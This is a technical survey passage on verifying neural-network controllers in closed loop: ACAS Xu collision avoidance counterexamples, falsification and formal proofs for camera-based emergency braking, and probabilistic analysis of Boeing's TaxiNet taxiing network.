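Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether the 45 networks keep an aircraft from colliding with an intruder under deliberately easy conditions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The two aircraft always start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the range in which the networks operate. The aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A real system would face harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

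Reachability analysis usually runs forwards from the starting states. With neural networks it tends to compute sets larger than the true ones, so an apparent collision may not be real. Bak and Tran ran it backwards:

1. Round the state before each network runs, to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees at first. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, and running them on an input is enough to learn the advice.
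2. Divide all the near-collision states into blocks. There are 4 blocks of position, 11 of own speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading, with 5 possible last pieces of advice and either level flight or changing altitude. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 blocks.
3. For each block, compute every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. While the advice stays fixed, the motion is linear, so this step is exact. The earlier set is $e^{-A_c}S$, where $S$ is the block and the matrix $A_c$ describes the motion under advice $c$.
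4. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard any state in which they would have given different advice.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no earlier states remain, the block is safe. If the search reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a path from a legitimate start to a near-collision.
6. Replay that path from its starting point with the original networks and no rounding. If the near-collision still happens, it is a real counterexample. If not, halve one of the rounding intervals and search again.

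Bak and Tran prove that this procedure must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a failure found in the original system, although in the worst case it could require rounding as fine as the computer's own arithmetic. A safety proof doesn't cover the original networks, which lack the rounding. Engineers could make the proof apply to the aircraft by building the rounding into its software, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

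### Collisions under ideal conditions

With the coarse first grid, the search usually found real counterexamples in less than a minute. Bak and Tran publish four in full:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Level | A turn began as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | Level | The advice turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
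| 964 | 1,198 | Changing | The advice to turn right continued through the final seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the intruder |
| 111 | 390 | Level | The advice flipped from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision |

The second case, a tail-chase, is the most troubling. The intruder came from behind and to the left, on a course that would have crossed behind the slower aircraft. For seven seconds the system correctly advised no turn. It then advised right turns for almost all of the remaining 54 seconds, which turned the aircraft nearly 90 degrees and brought the two within 254 feet of each other. Based on the published starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away with no collision avoidance.

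Bak and Tran think the last case was probably caused by a jump in the input for the intruder's direction. The networks receive this direction as an angle between −180 and +180 degrees. Both extremes mean directly behind the aircraft, so a tiny movement by an intruder there can change the input from one to the other. The advice flipped when this happened. Like the discarded tracking history in Uber's car, the jump is a fault in how one part of the system passes information to the next. A proof about a network's output in a small region on one side of the jump would not reveal it.

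Bak and Tran's proof succeeded only when they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof used finer rounding, required 3.7 million cases, and took about 32 minutes on a large server. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found the third counterexample in the table. The proof checks separation only once a second, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in under half a second. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

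Earlier closed-loop proofs had also succeeded by narrowing the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved simplified horizontal and vertical systems safe for aircraft whose motion stays within set bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 hours of processor time. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in about a minute. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, verified the networks without rounding in ten scenarios, including a head-on approach and two tail-chases, but each proof covered only a small set of starting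 positions. In one of their safe scenarios, an intruder at 900 feet per second chases an aircraft at 463, so proving one tail-chase safe is little evidence that another is safe.

### What random simulation missed

Developers normally look for such failures by simulating large numbers of encounters. An earlier evaluation of the networks simulated 1.5 million encounters, drawn from models of how aircraft really manoeuvre and with sensor noise included, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000. It is not possible to tell from that figure whether the noise or the networks' advice caused the near-collisions. Bak and Tran therefore ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under their own ideal assumptions, with starting states chosen at random across the whole operating range, and repeated each experiment a hundred times.

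| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Highest own speed in any simulated failure | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At 0.07 failures per batch, about 14 batches in 15 would have no failures, so a developer who ran just one would probably conclude that the system was safe when altitude changed.

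The simulations were also misleading about when failures occur. In 150 million level-flight runs, every near-collision involved an intruder flying at 928 feet per second or more, but the backward search found the failure with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. An engineer relying on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that the system was safe except near very fast aircraft.

Katz, Moss and colleagues point out that estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes billions of simulated encounters, a problem that is worse for cars because much of their testing happens on real roads. Importance sampling reduces the number of encounters needed by generating dangerous ones more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Adaptive stress testing, a form of falsification, trains an algorithm to search for the most likely failures.

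Results also depend heavily on how the intruder flies. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million level-flight simulations across the full range of speeds and headings. About eight ended in a near-collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with between 400 and 600 when it held a constant turn.

### What counts as safe

Bak and Tran examined a research prototype, whereas the version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted for airliners uses a table. They searched for failures only in the networks, not in the table the networks imitate, so their results do not establish that compression caused the failures. The angle jump probably comes from the networks, but the table might also advise a hopeless turn when a slow aircraft meets a very fast one.

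A more basic reply is that perfect safety is the wrong standard. An intruder that is faster than the aircraft and keeps turning towards it can always force a near-collision, as Sheikhi and Bak note. The rules of ACAS X themselves contain states in which the best action is to give no advice although a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would help. Aviation authorities therefore accept a relative measure, the risk ratio:

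$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}$$

Katz, Moss and colleagues report that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), ACAS X lowers the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of simulated encounters.

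The risk ratio is an average over encounters, weighted by how often they occur. The weights come from statistical models of air traffic, and the models used for ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Bak and Tran's property counts every state in the operating range equally, however rare. Their tail-chase involves a 78 mph aircraft and an intruder at 750 mph, close to the speed of sound, and hardly any real encounters look like that. But not all the counterexamples are so unrealistic. The failure with the slower intruder involves speeds of about 76 and 266 mph, which are plausible for a small drone and a propeller-driven airliner.

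The risk ratio also offsets the collisions a system causes against those it prevents. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without any system. One design prevents 900 of these but causes 20 new ones, and another prevents 880 and causes none. Both have a risk ratio of 0.12, even though the first creates danger in 20 encounters that would have been safe without it. Bak and Tran rightly raise this objection about their tail-chase. The ratio is still the right basis for deciding whether aircraft should carry a system at all, since rejecting one that prevents most collisions would lead to more deaths. But it gives engineers little help in finding the encounters their design makes worse, whereas a search for counterexamples looks for them directly.

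*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) tries to combine the two standards. It adapts probabilistic model checking, a method for computing how likely a system is to reach a bad state, to give a guarantee about a network's behaviour over time. The guarantee is a probability instead of a yes or no, and it depends on the probabilities assumed for both aircraft's movements.

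### Closed-loop work in 2025 and 2026

Component proofs have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties from 2017, tested in 186 combinations of network and property, and gives each tool 116 seconds per combination. The slowest successful proof in 2017 took about 50 hours.

Closed-loop tools have their own annual contest, which uses an easier aircraft problem. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, which advises only on climbing and descending. Three numbers and the previous advice describe an encounter, and the aircraft's horizontal speed is constant. The 2026 contest again had 12 benchmarks, and four tools took part (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). No closed-loop result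 on the 45 ACAS Xu networks appears to have come out in either year. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of the time probably could not handle the full problem, which allows every speed and heading.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run a network on every grid point of the original table and store the points it gets wrong in a small second table. In flight, the software checks the second table first and uses the network only if the point isn't there. For simplified horizontal and vertical systems, this combination matches the original table at every grid point. It also shrinks the horizontal system almost 1,000-fold and the vertical one more than 10-fold.

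This removes errors due to compression, at least if the software rounds each state to a grid point before looking it up. But the guarantee still covers only a component, and its specification is the table. If the table's advice leads two aircraft into a near-collision, the compressed system will give the same advice.

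## Emergency braking: finding which perception errors cause a crash

Unlike the collision-avoidance networks, an automatic emergency braking system has to work out the distance to an obstacle from camera images. A camera films the road, a network detects the obstacle or estimates its distance, and a controller decides how hard to brake. In the simplest versions, the obstacle stands still and the car drives straight towards it. Two numbers then describe the state, the distance $d$ and the car's speed $v$. The system-level property is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle:

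$$\mathbf{G}\,(d > 0)$$

The formula does not show which of the network's mistakes are dangerous. Researchers have used simulation to search for the dangerous ones and, more recently, have tried to prove that there are none.

### An always-right and an always-wrong classifier

A direct search for crashes would have to try combinations of speed, distance and image, and there are far too many images. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, shrink the search by leaving the images out at first. Their main test system is a simulated car that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance exactly. Further out, the system relies on an image classifier that reports whether there is a car ahead. The search has five steps:

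1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. Any crash here has a cause other than misclassification.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and simulate again. Some starts are still safe, because radar picks up the obstacle in time.
3. Keep only the starts that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. If $U^+$ and $U^-$ are the sets of safe starts with the two classifiers, this *region of uncertainty* is $U^+ \setminus U^-$.
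4. Generate images only for the distances in this region, run the real network on them, and record its mistakes.
5. Simulate the whole system with those mistakes. A crash is a counterexample to the system-level property. If the car stops in time, the mistake was harmless and the search goes on.

The images in step 4 show a car on a desert road. The generator can change only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, so 1,000 evenly spread samples cover the possibilities fairly well. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, tended to recognise a car in either lane but to miss one in the middle of the road. Some of these misses caused crashes:

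| Starting speed | Starting distance | Obstacle ahead | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Missed | −24.6 m (crash) |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Missed | 7.7 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Missed | −23.9 m (crash) |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Moved to one side and recognised | 9.1 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Missed | 9.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Missed | −24.4 m (crash) |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Moved to one side and recognised | 12.4 m |

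A negative gap is how far the simulated car travelled past the obstacle after driving through it. At 25 mph, failing to detect the obstacle from 40 metres caused a crash, but failing to detect it from 45 metres did not, and nobody could have learned this from the images alone. A newer network, Inception-v3, classified more of the images correctly. The search still found an isolated miss among its correct answers, but it made no difference because the obstacle was less than five metres away, where the system uses radar.

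In a second experiment, the car had only a camera and had to brake for cows. Its network was 95% accurate on a validation set of about 200 images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position and angle and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images. Most of these misclassifications made the car hit the cow.

The five-step method assumes that the worst possible classifier is one that is always wrong. This is plausible for a braking system that only needs to detect whether something is there, but it is not true in general. Uber's car lost Herzberg's tracking history when her label changed, so a constant wrong label would have preserved it. In a search, a badly drawn region only causes the method to miss some crashes. The paper suggests using the same decomposition for proofs, where the assumption would need to be justified.

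### Searching whole scenes

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a general toolkit built on the same principle. The user supplies a simulator, a description of the scenes that may occur, and a property the whole system should satisfy. VerifAI then varies features of the scene, such as the positions and colours of cars, rather than individual pixels. After each run it computes how close the car came to violating the property, and it can use that number to choose a next scene that is more likely to cause a failure.

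In one example, a car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI found that the network could not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. The toolkit collects such failures in a table so engineers can look for features they share and generate new training images from them.

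A failure found in simulation may not occur on a real road. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked this with a real automated car and a pedestrian dummy at a test track in California. The car turned right while the dummy crossed in front of it and hesitated partway. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it hesitated, and the team reproduced selected cases on the track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore a good guide to which track tests to run, but some cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

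### Scoring detectors by their effect on driving

Developers also need to compare detectors, and the usual scores count a missed parked car in the distance the same as a missed car braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weight errors by their effect on the car's plan. They trained a network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will drive, given the objects around it. Their score compares its predictions for the true objects, $o^*$, with those for the detected objects, $\hat{o}$:

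$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \;\|\; p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o})\,\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores zero. Missing a fast vehicle nearby raises the score more than missing a slow one far away, although nobody wrote that rule into the score. When PKL and a standard score disagreed about which errors were worse, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

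Human agreement is weak evidence about crashes, though, and PKL measures a change of plan, which may not be dangerous. Braking for an object that isn't there can change the plan as much as failing to brake for a real one. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in a complete simulated driving system. A conventional benchmark score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size and heading, predicted driving performance better than average precision did. They advise against relying on planner-centred scores alone.

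Models that plan from camera images also have this problem. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found that these models' errors on recorded data predicted failures in simulated driving even less well than earlier studies had reported. Small errors can build up in a closed loop. A score that used the model's own uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%.

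Other researchers build the weights from physical quantities. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, account for an object's speed, distance, size and direction, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, because misjudging the lane changes which objects seem to be in the car's way. It combines everything into one score between 0 and 1, but according to the paper, the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

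Choosing the right weights requires a precise statement of the car's task. In Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a car must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and drive on if not. Developers often try to maximise recall, the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. Higher recall usually brings more false alarms, which make the car stop at empty crossings and also break the requirement. The chapter therefore uses the detector's error rates to calculate how likely the car is to meet its requirement.

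A planner that sees a group of pedestrians has to know that someone is there, but not how many people there are. On real lidar data, a standard detector found 64% of individual pedestrians within ten metres. In scans where pedestrians were the only labelled objects in that range, it correctly reported "pedestrians and nothing else" 72% of the time. The second figure can overstate the detector's performance, because finding one person behind the car counts as a success even if it misses another in front. The chapter's remedy is to divide the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car and score each separately.

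### Training on the consequences

The same information can go into training. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, let a detector drive a simulated car and reward it according to how the drive turns out. Four rules determine the result. The car must avoid collisions, keep enough distance to stop, not brake without need, and keep moving when the road is clear. The conventional controller breaks none of these rules when it receives the true positions of objects, under the paper's assumptions, so violations point to perception errors. The team compared three versions of the detector, and trained all of them in clear weather only:

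| | Reward for accuracy | Reward for rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, clear weather | 105.6 | 76.5 | 102.3 |
| Rule violations, fog | 479.3 | 129.4 | 164.0 |
| Accuracy on objects the rules cover, clear weather | 54% | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy on objects the rules cover, fog | 25% | 63% | 69% |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear weather | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Accuracy on other objects, fog | 5% | 40% | 60% |

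In clear weather, the detector trained on the rules was better at finding the objects that mattered and somewhat worse at finding the rest, as one would hope. The results in fog are harder to interpret because training on the rules also improved accuracy on objects that the rules ignore, from 5% to 40%. Something else may have contributed, such as chance differences between training runs, but the tables give no spread across repeated runs.

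A detector trained this way also inherits the gaps in its rules. These rules and the controller consider only objects ahead in the car's own lane, so they would ignore a pedestrian walking towards that lane from the side, as Herzberg was, until she reached it.

### Proof with generated images

A proof that the car never crashes has to cover every image the camera could produce, and nobody can define that set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, follow earlier work in replacing the camera with a perception surrogate. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training examples. Its generator takes the distance $d$ and four numbers $z$, called latents, which represent everything else that might vary. For a car five metres ahead, the proof then has to cover all images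 the generator can produce for $d = 5$, which a verification tool can handle, instead of all possible camera images.

The generator, the perception network, the controller and the physics together form a single function from one state to the next:

$$(d_{k+1}, v_{k+1}) = D\big(d_k,\; v_k,\; C(R(d_k, z_k),\, v_k)\big)$$

$R$ generates the image, $C$ uses it to estimate the distance and choose a braking command, and $D$ computes the car's motion over the next 0.05 seconds. Reachability analysis can follow whole sets of states through this function. Cai and colleagues divide the possible starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second (67 mph), into 10,000 cells. A cell is verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image the generator can produce from the permitted range of latents. It is falsified if at least one simulated run from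 it ends in a crash.

The first attempt verified no cells, not even for a car that was 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but a cell is 60 centimetres wide. The analysis rounds its result up to whole cells, so it adds another cell at each step. After about 100 steps, the included cells reach the obstacle because of rounding alone. The fix is to join several steps into one large network and round only at the end. Joining two steps gave 384 verified cells, and joining three gave 2,669. Longer chains took the verification tool too long.

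Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) finished this benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They first simulated 5,000 random starts in each cell to find crashes. For cells where they found none, they computed forwards which states the system could reach, splitting a cell into smaller ones if the result was too coarse. If this failed, they joined several steps together. If that also failed, they worked backwards from the collision to show that the states reached so far could not lead to it. Forward analysis with splitting verified 2,759 cells, joining steps verified only 3, and backward analysis verified 3,774.

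| Version | Camera model | Procedure | Verified | Falsified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 20 commands a second | GAN | Up to three joined steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, 20 commands a second | Same GAN | Combined, 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, 10 commands a second | Larger GAN | Up to three joined steps | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
| Colour, 20 commands a second | World model | Combined, 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

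The complete greyscale result took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a graphics processor), about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had left open. For the colour version, the original GAN made the problem too large for the processor's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a *world model*, here a small network that draws the scene from the car's state and a physical quantity, the height of the sun. They also used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's. After 550 GPU-hours, 1,825 cells were still open, 1,822 of them because the team had not yet analysed them. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

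### How much of the grid depends on perception

Perception can affect the outcome in only about 30% of the benchmark's combinations of speed and distance. At full braking the car slows by about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In roughly 32% of the combinations, a crash is therefore certain whatever the network does. With no braking command, the car still slows by about 2.5 m/s², which is enough to stop it in time in roughly 39% of them.

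This repeats the comparison of an always-right and an always-wrong classifier, applied to braking commands. About 3,300 of the 3,464 falsified cells contain states from which no braking could prevent the crash, so the perception network and the controller can be responsible for only a small share of the failures. The "65% verified" figure is therefore a poor measure of the network's accuracy.

The property also doesn't rule out needless braking. A controller that braked fully at every image would satisfy the property wherever that is physically possible, but it would be useless in traffic. A fuller specification would need something like Fan and colleagues' rules against braking without cause.

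### The more accurate network is harder to verify

Akinwande and colleagues gave each of three perception networks 10 GPU-hours on the colour benchmark to see how the choice of network affects the computation a proof requires. Two of the networks use attention, a design in which each part of an image can influence how the network interprets every other part.

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells verified |
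|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The large network had less than half the distance error of the convolutional one, but each proof took about an hour instead of five minutes. Attention and larger size both reduced the number of verified cells. The small attention network, which was similar to the convolutional one in size and accuracy, had roughly half as many verified cells, and the large network had less than a fifth as many as the small one.

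These figures measure how much work a proof takes, so they aren't evidence that the large network is less safe. But they give a developer with a fixed budget a reason to choose the less accurate network. Cai and colleagues found a similar conflict when they reduced the control rate from 20 commands a second to 5, which made the car much easier to verify but slightly worse. The share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each step and rounding matters less, while the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 4.4%.

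On this benchmark, the easily verified network looks like a reasonable choice. At 20 metres per second, the car travels one metre between braking commands, so 0.2 metres of average error is a small loss. On a real road the choice is less clear, because a larger network may also perform better in conditions that the proof does not cover. The benchmark images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, about one six-hundredth of the 1,000 by 600 pixels in the earlier example, and the difference in the computation needed for verification would probably grow with image size.

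### From the generator to the camera

All these guarantees apply only to the surrogate. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formal connects their world model to the camera it replaces. They also don't claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

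The greyscale proof in particular covers very little visual variation, in effect nearly the same image every time for a given distance. The GAN is designed for latents drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the proof allows each of the four latents to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall inside that range in about four of every billion random draws.

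That image is not a very good likeness either. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the greyscale GAN scored 0.449 against simulated camera frames. This comparison may be unfair, because the GAN's training images are unpublished and may have shown different scenes. The colour world model scored 0.823 and the colour GAN scored 0.489, although the world model has less than a hundredth as many parameters. But the frames came from a driving simulator, so even a model that matched them perfectly would still differ from a real road wherever the simulator does. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise criticises earlier surrogate proofs for not allowing for a shift between the model and real data.

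A crash found in simulation is easier to check than a proof, because a team can try to reproduce the crash on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did. Track tests can only sample the infinitely many combinations of state and image that a proof covers.

The world model makes one of the proof's assumptions easier to check. The GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether current conditions fall within the range that the proof covers. The world model's only latent is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, which a car can calculate from its clock and position. The model leaves out rain, dirt on the lens and unfamiliar types of vehicle, and each would need its own latent or some other check during operation.

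## Aircraft taxiing by camera: deriving what perception must deliver

Engineers can also analyse a camera-based closed loop without generated images. They measure how often the network gives each wrong answer in each situation, then analyse the rest of the machine with those error rates in place of the camera. Or they can work backwards and calculate which wrong answers the rest of the machine can tolerate.

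Researchers have tried both on TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. (A smaller taxiing network also served as a test for the learned camera models of Akinwande and colleagues.) TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line, and a controller steers using the two estimates. Boeing's taxiway dimensions lead to two system-level properties:

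- The aircraft never gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then leave the taxiway.
- Its heading never differs from the line's direction by more than 35 degrees, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

TaxiNet's estimates are wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. Both averages are well inside the limits, but they don't show how likely the aircraft is to exceed those limits.

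### A table in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. Their analysis has five steps:

1. Divide the taxiway into five bands (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the heading into three (left, straight and right).
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose true position and heading are known, and count how often it gives each estimate. Developers call the resulting table a *confusion matrix*.
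3. Turn the counts into probabilities by dividing each one by the total for its true state.
4. Write simple rules for the controller, which can go straight, turn left or turn right, and for the aircraft, which moves between bands and headings in response.
5. Combine everything into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and give it to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

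If $\alpha(s, \hat{s})$ is the probability that TaxiNet reports $\hat{s}$ when the true state is $s$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\, f(s,\, g(\hat{s})) = s'} \alpha(s, \hat{s})$$

where $g$ is the controller and $f$ the aircraft's motion. The sum adds up every estimate, right or wrong, that leads the controller to a command that takes the aircraft to $s'$. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever breaks a limit within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second, and a larger network would not slow it down, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

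### What one accuracy figure hides

TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct band for 70% of the images. The counts show that its errors are very uneven:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 96% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 52% |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but points right. In the model, it breaks the heading limit if the controller now turns it further right. The controller does this in two cases:

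- TaxiNet reports the position correctly (probability 0.842) but reports that the aircraft points left (0.107).
- TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is left of the line (0.01) and points left or straight ahead (0.484).

The probability of breaking the limit in the next step is therefore

$$0.842 \times 0.107 + 0.01 \times 0.484 \approx 0.095.$$

If the aircraft points left instead, the dangerous command is a left turn. TaxiNet never output "right" for an image taken while pointing left, so that command can result only if TaxiNet places the aircraft right of the line (0.148) and outputs a straight heading (0.043). That gives a probability of $0.148 \times 0.043 \approx 0.006$. The risk is fifteen times higher when the aircraft points right, which the overall accuracy of 70% does not show. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why TaxiNet does better when the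 aircraft points left, and they recommend training on more of the situations where it does badly.

The errors also tend to push the aircraft right, which is the more dangerous direction. When the aircraft starts centred and straight, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. Running the published model forward gives about a 17% chance that the aircraft breaks one of the two limits within ten decisions.

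That number is not a forecast for a real aircraft. The band for "pointing right" covers roughly 12 to 35 degrees, and the model counts any further right turn from that band as a violation, even though an aircraft at 12 degrees would have room to recover. The comparison between left and right is more informative than the absolute figures, because the same simplification affects both directions.

### Discarding doubtful images

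Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to misjudge. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in the network's internal values that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern occurred in 755 images, and the network made errors that large on all of them. When an image matches one of the chosen patterns, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it stops.

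The guard passes 82.1% of the images. On those, heading accuracy is 76% instead of 70%, and position accuracy is 66% instead of 62%. The risk in the model falls by about half, even though these accuracy gains are small. For an aircraft on the centre line pointing right, the chance of breaking the heading limit in the next step drops from 0.095 to 0.047, and the chance of breaking either limit within ten decisions drops from about 17% to about 9%. The risk falls this much because the guard removes many of the most harmful errors. The share of right-pointing images that TaxiNet reports as pointing left falls from 10.7% to 4.8%.

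When the guard rejects a picture, the next one, taken a moment later in the same light and from almost the same place, will often have the same problem. If each picture were an independent chance, ten rejections in a row would have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Because the pictures are so similar, long runs of rejections are more likely than that, and the guard may be more disruptive than the figure suggests.

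### Working out the demand from the rest of the system

The confusion matrix tells engineers how risky a given network is, but they would also like to know what to require of the next one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive this requirement from the controller and the aircraft alone. They use no images and no error rates:

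1. Check the system with perfect perception, and repair the controller if the aircraft breaks a limit.
2. Let perception report anything at all, and find every sequence of events that ends with a broken limit.
3. Work backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could still have prevented it, and mark that estimate as forbidden.
4. Merge situations that perception's outputs cannot tell apart. If an estimate would be dangerous in any of the merged situations, forbid it in all of them.
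5. Keep every sequence of estimates that contains nothing forbidden.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding requirement on the perception module that still guarantees the aircraft stays within its limits. If a module violates it, the aircraft can exceed those limits. The assumption covers fog, darkness and deliberate attacks on the camera, because it was derived without assuming that the module's estimates were reasonable.

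The method uses this assumption to extract a local specification for each true state, which lists the estimates that are safe there. The simplest version has three bands of position and three of heading, so perception has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points right, only three of them are safe: "centre, pointing right", "right, straight" and "right, pointing right". The first two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only command that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

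The published error rates show how well TaxiNet meets each specification. The last two columns below combine those rates, assuming that errors in position and heading are independent:

| True position and heading | Safe outputs (of 9) | TaxiNet exactly right | TaxiNet safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, pointing left | 6 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, pointing right | 6 | 50% | 90% |
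| Left, straight | 6 | 22% | 99% |
| Right, straight | 6 | 41% | 88% |
| Left, pointing left | 3 | 31% | 97% |
| Right, pointing right | 3 | 31% | 74% |

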